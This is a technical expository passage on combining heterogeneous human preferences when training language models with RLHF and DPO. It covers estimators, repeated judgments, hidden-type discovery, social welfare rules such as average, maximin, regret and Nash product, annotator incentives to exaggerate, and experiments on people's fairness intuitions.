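Anonymous judgments can be enough to recover the ranking by average reward, given a suitable assumption about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's reward differences are symmetric around the average. If some people favour answer 1 by 2 more than the average person, equally many favour it by 2 less. Economists often make the stronger assumption that preferences follow a normal distribution.

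Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average reward. If two answers have the same average reward, the people who favor one balance the people who favor the other, and the pooled rate is exactly 50 percent. Raising one answer's reward for everyone makes each person more likely to choose it, so the pooled rate rises above 50 percent. The 40/60 example is not symmetric, since 40 percent of people are 2.60 above the average and 60 percent are 1.73 below it.

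Standard training can go wrong even when preferences are symmetric, because it tries to match the size of every win rate with one reward function. Aouad and colleagues show that this gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable, so people who care a great deal about the answers have less influence than people who hardly care. When the features of the compared answers follow a normal distribution, a person's weight is the average of p(1−p) across comparisons, where p is the probability that they prefer one answer to the other. For a single comparison, p(1−p) is 0.16 if p is 0.2 and 0.0475 if p is 0.95.

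The sign estimator instead selects the reward function that matches the most individual judgments, counting every mismatch equally. A function matches the most judgments about a pair when it ranks the majority's choice higher. If preferences are symmetric, the average reward function does this for every pair, so no other function can match more judgments. The method recovers the order of the answers but not the size of the differences between them.

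Finding the best function exactly is computationally hard, so the developer uses a smooth approximation and makes it steeper during training. The method's error also falls fairly slowly as data is added. When reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of judgments, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", language-model simulations of real people based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. The twins judged pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. With 200,000 judgments, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 41 degrees, compared with 63 degrees for standard training. The sign estimator ranked about 8 percent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 12 percent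 for standard training. The twins' preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption. But the twins were quite alike, differing by only 10 percentage points on average in how likely they were to prefer an answer. The method could do worse where a small group has much more at stake than everyone else, as in the Pell Grant example.

### Several judgments from the same person

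A developer who doesn't want to assume symmetry can collect more than one judgment from each person and record which judgments came from the same person, without knowing anyone's name.

Suppose we ask each person in the 40/60 example to compare the two answers twice, and they choose independently each time. The probability that someone chooses answer 1 both times is 0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.385. If everybody were indifferent, it would be 0.25, so we can tell that people differ. But we still can't tell which answer is better, because the probability is also 0.385 in the swapped population. A third judgment lets us distinguish the two populations, because the probability that someone chooses answer 1 all three times is 0.348 in the original population and 0.307 in the swapped one.

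Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgments to improve DPO. If m is the average reward difference between two answers and V is its variance across people, then

pooled rate ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ and measures how it curves. DPO in effect leaves out the second term. They prove that standard statistical methods can't estimate V from anonymous judgments, but pairs of judgments from the same person make it possible. The pairs can be about different questions, since a model trained on them can predict how often people would repeat a choice. In a small simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO preferred a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward. The correction is only approximate, and it can't break the tie in the 40/60 example, where even the paired judgments are the same for both populations.

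Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions are enough to recover the whole ranking. They assume that rewards are bounded and that a person's repeated choices are independent. One of their methods uses the identity

ln(p/(1−p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …, where q = 1 − p.

The left side is a person's reward difference. With d repetitions, we can estimate the first d terms for each person without bias and then average over people. In the 40/60 example, the first two terms average to zero. The third term brings the estimate to about 0.01, and after ten terms it is 0.16, less than half of the true value of 0.35.

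The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repetitions needed is proportional to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between any two options. Halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repetitions. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case, though one of their methods needs only a constant number per person on average, because it rarely uses many.

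Existing data often don't contain this many repetitions. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and these weren't all on the same comparison. Asking people to repeat a comparison is also awkward because they may remember their first answer.

### Learning only from agreement

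Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can learn the ranking of answers by average reward if it knows everyone's type and can have a person of each type judge every pair. To do this, it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

For example, suppose two equally common types prefer answer 1 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.2. Both choose answer 1 in 19 percent of cases, and both choose answer 2 in 4 percent. When they agree, the odds in favour of answer 1 are therefore 19 to 4, or 4.75, which is the product of the two types' separate odds, 19 and 0.25. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of a type's odds is its reward difference, so the two reward differences add up to the logarithm of 4.75, or 1.56. Dividing by the number of types gives the average difference, 0.78.

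This method discards 77 percent of the cases in the example, and usually more as the number of types grows. Shirali and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable with more than three types if the developer trains the language model directly on the judgments, as DPO does. Any such method that is guaranteed to find the best model given enough data must ignore every case where the types disagree.

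They tested the method by training Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on judgments from three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The measure of success was how often the result agreed with the true average reward about which of two answers was better:

| | Standard training on pooled judgments | Training on unanimous judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
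| Language model trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The comparison doesn't count the discarded judgments. For each pair of answers, the researchers drew new judgments from the simulated types until all three agreed, which a developer can't do with real people.

A developer can use all the judgments by fitting a separate reward function for each type and averaging them. The developer then labels the data with the average and trains the language model as usual. This requires training and storing a reward model for every type.

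### Finding hidden types

Usually the developer doesn't know which types exist or who belongs to which. *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proposed an algorithm, EM-DPO, designed to discover the types while training a separate language model for each. It starts with several copies of a model and repeats two steps. First, it estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on all of that annotator's judgments. Then it retrains each type's model, giving more weight to judgments from annotators who probably belong to that type, and updates its estimate of how common each type is.

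The algorithm works best with several judgments from each annotator. Suppose two types of annotator are equally common. One prefers concise answers with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. An annotator who chooses a concise answer once has an 82 percent chance of belonging to the first type. If they choose the concise answer in four comparisons out of five, the chance is 98 percent. This calculation assumes we know what each type prefers, but EM-DPO has to estimate that while working out which type each annotator belongs to. Shirali and colleagues object that the method has no guarantee of success. When Aouad and colleagues tried a similar algorithm on their digital twins, it beat standard training with two types but got worse with three or five. The sign estimator did better without using information about who made which judgment.

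In an October 2025 version of their paper, Chidambaram and colleagues ask whether one judgment from each person is enough to identify the types. It isn't if people choose between two answers. Suppose half the population has some reward function and the other half has its exact opposite. The pooled rate is then 50 percent for every pair of answers, as it would be if everybody were indifferent. This doesn't matter to a company that wants one model with the highest average reward, since all answers have the same average in both the split population and the indifferent one. But a company that wants to give each person a suitable model can't tell that there are two types.

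Asking each person to choose the best of three answers can solve this problem. Suppose the rewards are 2, 0 and −2 for half the population and the reverse for the other half. People then choose the first answer 44 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the last one 44 percent. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get a third of the choices. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics to show that one such choice per person, from an unlimited number of people, determines how preferences are distributed. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the answers vary enough in those features. The subtitle of their May 2026 conference version, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences", still refers to this result.

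Other methods learn about a new user from that user's own judgments. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new user's reward function from a few examples. This could help a system adapt to someone whose type it doesn't know, but the system must again know that several judgments came from the same person.

All these methods assume that a judgment reflects a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can show whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people or from making them choose when neither option fits their view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators sometimes have no opinion or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness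 changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Repeated judgments can expose annotators who answer at random, but not those who consistently understand a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. An algorithm that looks for hidden types could treat these annotators as two groups with different preferences, even if they would agree once they understood the question the same way.

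## Rules for combining different people's preferences in trained models

Suppose a company knows each user type's reward function and how common each type is, despite the problems with anonymous data. If it trains a single model that can't see a user's type, it still has to decide how much of one type's reward to give up for another's.

A company that trains a model on pooled judgments chooses a rule for combining people's preferences without stating it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows such an implicit rule. Several newer methods make the rule explicit, but the survey adds that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

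### Four rules and four answers

Suppose types A and B are equally common, and the model can give one of four answers. The rewards below measure how much better each answer is than a refusal, which is worth 0 to both types. A type's regret is the reward of its favourite answer minus the reward of the answer it gets.

| | Type A | Type B | Average | Lowest | Largest regret | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
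| Answer 1 | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Answer 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | **2** | 16 |
| Answer 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4 | **18** |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 6 | 16 |

Each step down the table lowers type A's reward by 2 and raises type B's by 1. Under the average-reward rule, no step is worthwhile. Under the worst-off rule, which is maximin over persons applied to types, steps are worthwhile until the two rewards are equal. Minimizing the largest regret leads to answer 2, which leaves each type 2 short of its favourite. The product rule depends on proportional changes and leads to answer 3. Moving from answer 2 to answer 3 cuts type A's reward by a quarter and raises type B's by half, which increases the product. The next step cuts type A's reward by a third and raises type B's by a third, which lowers the product.

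A language model can also choose among answers at random, but in this example no mixture does better than the best single answer under any of the rules.

The rules differ in how they treat the sizes of the types. If type A made up less than a third of users, answer 4 would have the highest average. The worst-off and regret rules ignore size, so a type that includes one user in a million can decide the outcome. The product rule can account for size by using each type's share as an exponent.

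Shirali and colleagues favour the average. They say Chidambaram and colleagues designed EM-DPO to minimize a form of worst-case regret. The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Despite its name, the training method Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use the product. It searches for a model that no other model beats in pairwise comparisons of their answers.

### Training for the worst-off type

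Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the worst-off rule into language-model training. Their method sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward function to each group, and then trains the model to maximize

the lowest, over groups, of (expected reward − β × distance from the starting model).

Here β sets how strongly the method discourages the model from departing from its earlier behaviour.

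A theorem about training on a single reward function motivates the method. It gives a minimum for how far the resulting model falls short of a group's ideal model, and this minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In an experiment with film reviews, most annotators wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Standard training produced very positive reviews and ignored length. However, the theorem compares a shared model with one made for a single group, so some shortfall is unavoidable under any rule when groups want different things.

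The method also needs a good estimate of what the worst-off group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to make up about 20 percent of the population before it did roughly as well as the majority. With fewer minority annotators, the method learned the minority's reward function badly and so optimized the wrong objective for that group. Mukherjee and colleagues propose using everyone's judgments to learn which features of an answer people care about, and using each group's own judgments only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent in their experiments.

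Averaging judgments and averaging rewards can treat minorities differently. In the earlier example where 70 percent of people slightly prefer an answer and 30 percent strongly oppose it, training on pooled judgments chooses the answer, while the average-reward rule rejects it. The average-reward rule protects a minority only when the minority has enough at stake, and in the table above it leaves type B with a reward of 1. The distinction matters because critics of standard training often blame averaging for its treatment of minorities. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), for instance, argues that training on an averaged objective systematically disadvantages minority groups.

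### Why pairwise judgments favour the average

Pairwise judgments depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of type B's rewards in the table wouldn't change its members' choices. The four answers would then be worth 6, 7, 8 and 9 to them. Answer 1 would still have the highest average, but the worst-off rule would switch from answer 4 to answer 2, and the product rule from answer 3 to answer 1. More pairwise data wouldn't show which set of rewards is right.

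Proposition 3.1 in the paper by Shirali and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose a rule scores each answer using only the rewards that the types get from that answer, and ranks the answers in the same order for every set of reward functions that fits the data. Then, under mild conditions, the score must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant.

To see why, note that the ranking has to stay the same when we add any constant to any type's rewards. The comparison between two answers can therefore depend only on how much each type gains or loses by moving from one to the other. Let ψ turn a list of these gains and losses into a change in score. Moving from answer 1 to answer 3 must change the score by as much as moving from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3, so

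ψ(d + e) = ψ(d) + ψ(e),

where d and e list the gains and losses at each step. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. (A rule could also cube the final scores, say, but that wouldn't affect the ranking.) The proposition doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight each type by its share of users, because any other choice would count some people more than others.

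Adding 5 to type B's rewards doesn't affect minimax regret, even though it isn't a weighted sum. The proposition doesn't apply to minimax regret because it scores an answer partly by the rewards of other answers. Shirali and colleagues note that Borda count is exempt for the same reason. Scoring answers this way makes a rule sensitive to unchosen options, as described earlier. If we add a fifth answer worth −5 to type A and 8 to type B, none of the four rules selects it, but the single answer with the smallest worst-case regret changes from answer 2 to answer 3.

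Using the average also requires an assumption. A group's choices can be inconsistent because its members care little or because they choose carelessly. The Bradley–Terry model treats everyone as equally reliable, so it attributes the inconsistency to weak preferences. If type B's members are careless and their true reward differences are more than twice the estimates, answer 4 has the highest average.

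### Choosing a baseline

Supporters of the worst-off rule can reply that Proposition 3.1 shows only that they need more than pairwise data. If everyone's reward is measured from the same baseline, adding a constant to someone's rewards changes nothing, because it shifts the baseline by the same amount. The table uses a refusal as the baseline and sets its reward to 0.

The choice of baseline affects the result. Suppose the company measures rewards from its current model's answer, which is worth 3 to type A and 0 to type B. Type A's gains from the four answers are now 7, 5, 3 and 1, while type B's are still 1, 2, 3 and 4. The worst-off rule now favours answer 3, and the product rule favours answer 2. Type A does better under both rules than before, because the reward it already gets from the current answer no longer counts.

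To say which type is worst off, we have to assume that both are equally well off at the baseline, and we cannot test this assumption by comparing answers. Range normalization is another way to set the level, but it also changes the units. With normalized rewards, all four answers in the table have the same average reward.

### Limits on harm

A company can combine the average and worst-off rules by maximizing the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In the table, a minimum of 2 for each type leads to answer 2, a minimum of 3 leads to answer 3, and a minimum of 4 leads to answer 4.

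In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out how to do this for a whole model. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and use a random choice between two answers as the baseline.

Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and that one of two answers has 2 more units of detail and 1 fewer of warmth. A model that chooses this answer 90 percent of the time does so 40 percentage points more often than a coin toss would. Relative to the coin toss, it therefore delivers 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 more detail and 0.4 less warmth. Averaging these amounts over all the questions users ask gives a list with one number per feature, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the model's impact:

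ψ = average of (feature difference × (probability of choosing the first answer − ½)).

This list is enough to calculate how the model affects anyone. Someone who values each unit of detail at 1 and each unit of warmth at 3 gets 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 from the model in the example, so they would be better off with a coin toss. Someone who values both at 1 gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in ψ, even though the probabilities depend on the model's parameters in a complicated way. The set of achievable impacts is convex, meaning that any blend of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least as a limit. Finding the best model is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Guaranteeing each person a minimum welfare adds one linear constraint per person.

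Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that imposing these minimums is equivalent to maximizing total welfare with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below them. In the table, doubling type B's weight makes all four answers tie, and the minimum determines which one is chosen. If the designer sets the minimum at the highest level everyone can reach together, the result is the worst-off rule, with total welfare breaking any ties. The designer could instead ensure that nobody does worse than with a coin toss, or that nobody loses more than 5 percent of the most they could have gained.

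The designer can also set a minimum for the total utility of a group's members. This protection is weaker, since one member's gain can make up for another's loss.

### Why pooled training rewards exaggeration

All of this assumes that people's judgments are honest. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference for one answer sometimes chooses the other. If they always choose their preferred answer, they look like someone with a much stronger preference and pull the model further in their direction, without having to lie about which answer they prefer.

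Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under pooled training a person always gains by exaggerating more, whatever the others do. They assume that the training questions match the ones users later ask and that each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question.

This incentive disappears if everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, because nobody can then express a stronger preference. Pooled training then has the same expected effect on welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and doing what they would do. Economists call this a random dictatorship. It gives people no reason to misreport, but it ignores how much they care. If a large majority has a slight preference and a small minority has a very strong one, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the available welfare.

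Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss on four sets of real choices. They estimated each participant's utility function from that person's own comparisons:

| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost under a random dictatorship | Unseen choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Answers from language models | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
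| Who should receive donated food | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The random dictatorship lost more welfare when people were more evenly divided. Participants mostly agreed about what should count in a recipient's favour on kidneys and food, but disagreed about how much it should count. On trolley problems and language models, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

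The data on language models came from 2,387 annotators. Some of them did worse than they would have with a coin toss under pooled training, a random dictatorship, and even when the model maximized total welfare. Guaranteed minimums prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because protecting a few annotators left everyone else worse off.

The last column of the table is a reason for caution about the trolley problems, because a utility function that predicts 60 percent of someone's choices is a weak basis for estimating how much a policy harms them. The kidney results are more reliable. A model with curved utility functions predicted those choices slightly better, but acting on the simpler functions would lose only 1.1 percent of the welfare.

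### What people endorse

One way to choose between the rules is to ask people which results they find fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked participants in the United States to pick the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the first proposal saves one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, while a second saves every group $51. The savings from the first proposal have the larger sum ($203 against $153), but those from the second have the larger product.

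When the two rules disagreed, participants favoured the product. Without visual aids, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, including one designed to make the sum easy to see, 145 to 165 matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. In a separate comparison, participants also preferred the product to the worst-off rule.

The word "compromise" may have encouraged participants to look for something every group could accept. The result may also depend on the baseline. If every saving in the scenario were $100 larger, the unequal proposal would have the larger product, since 101 × 201 × 201 is more than 151 × 151 × 151. We can't conclude that participants care about the product itself without knowing whether they would also switch to the unequal proposal. Some of them may instead object to leaving a group with almost nothing.

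Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which about 2,500 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to want the assistant to help the worst-off members, and more often mentioned fairness when explaining why. Attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference. Participants who learned their position only after choosing were also more likely to stand by their original choice, even if it no longer served their interests.

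These studies seem to support the worst-off rule, while Moore and colleagues found more support for the product. The results are compatible because Weidinger's participants could choose only between helping the worst off and maximizing the group's total. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred maximizing the total to maximizing the minimum. Many people may want to give the worst off extra weight without giving them absolute priority.

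The sum and the product often give the same result. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets, the rules disagreed in 0.7 percent of cases in a set of trolley problems and 15 percent in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas.

### The objection to combining preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy combined preferences under any of these rules. One reason is that annotators' judgments often aren't about their own welfare. Someone who labels an answer harmful is applying a standard, and may apply it badly. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgments will probably cause harm. Even accurate reports of what people want may not be enough to decide what a model should do. Most users might enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright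 holders could have a veto.

They also argue that a single system serving humanity's combined preferences is politically unrealistic, because no company capable of building one has an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. They would prefer people to negotiate separate standards for each kind of system, as with traffic rules for cars. Ideally, nobody affected could reasonably reject these standards.

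Another worry is that a single target excludes answers people would accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians whether answers to locally relevant questions were acceptable, with three people judging three answers to each question. Someone asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, could reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. At least two answers had majority support for 79 percent of the 107 questions, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

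The 79 percent figure doesn't show that participants' disagreements reflect different cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. Acceptability judgments could also be useful for the worst-off rule, since "just acceptable" could serve as a baseline if people mean the same thing by it.

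A defender of aggregation can accept much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say. They distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard we use to judge the results. A utilitarian could support a veto for copyright holders because people are better off when authors have a reason to write. On this view, combining people's welfare is still the right goal, and the mistake is to add up annotators' judgments as though they measured welfare.

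The defender can also argue that weighing people against each other is unavoidable when they share a model. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, any model that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for another maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. If negotiators agree on such a model, their agreement implies weights, whether or not they discussed any. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar point about pooled training, where the choice of annotators already sets weights. They want these choices to be open to challenge, but leave the question of who should make them to others.

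Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that weights calculated afterwards only describe an agreement, and that the agreement is justified because people had good reason to accept it. But negotiation needs a baseline too, because what people will accept depends on what they would have without an agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that fairness may require a fair starting position, but don't try to settle what that is. They suggest that if people can't agree, each group could often run its own system, as long as it doesn't place serious burdens on others. That would work for an assistant's tone, but not for a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it.
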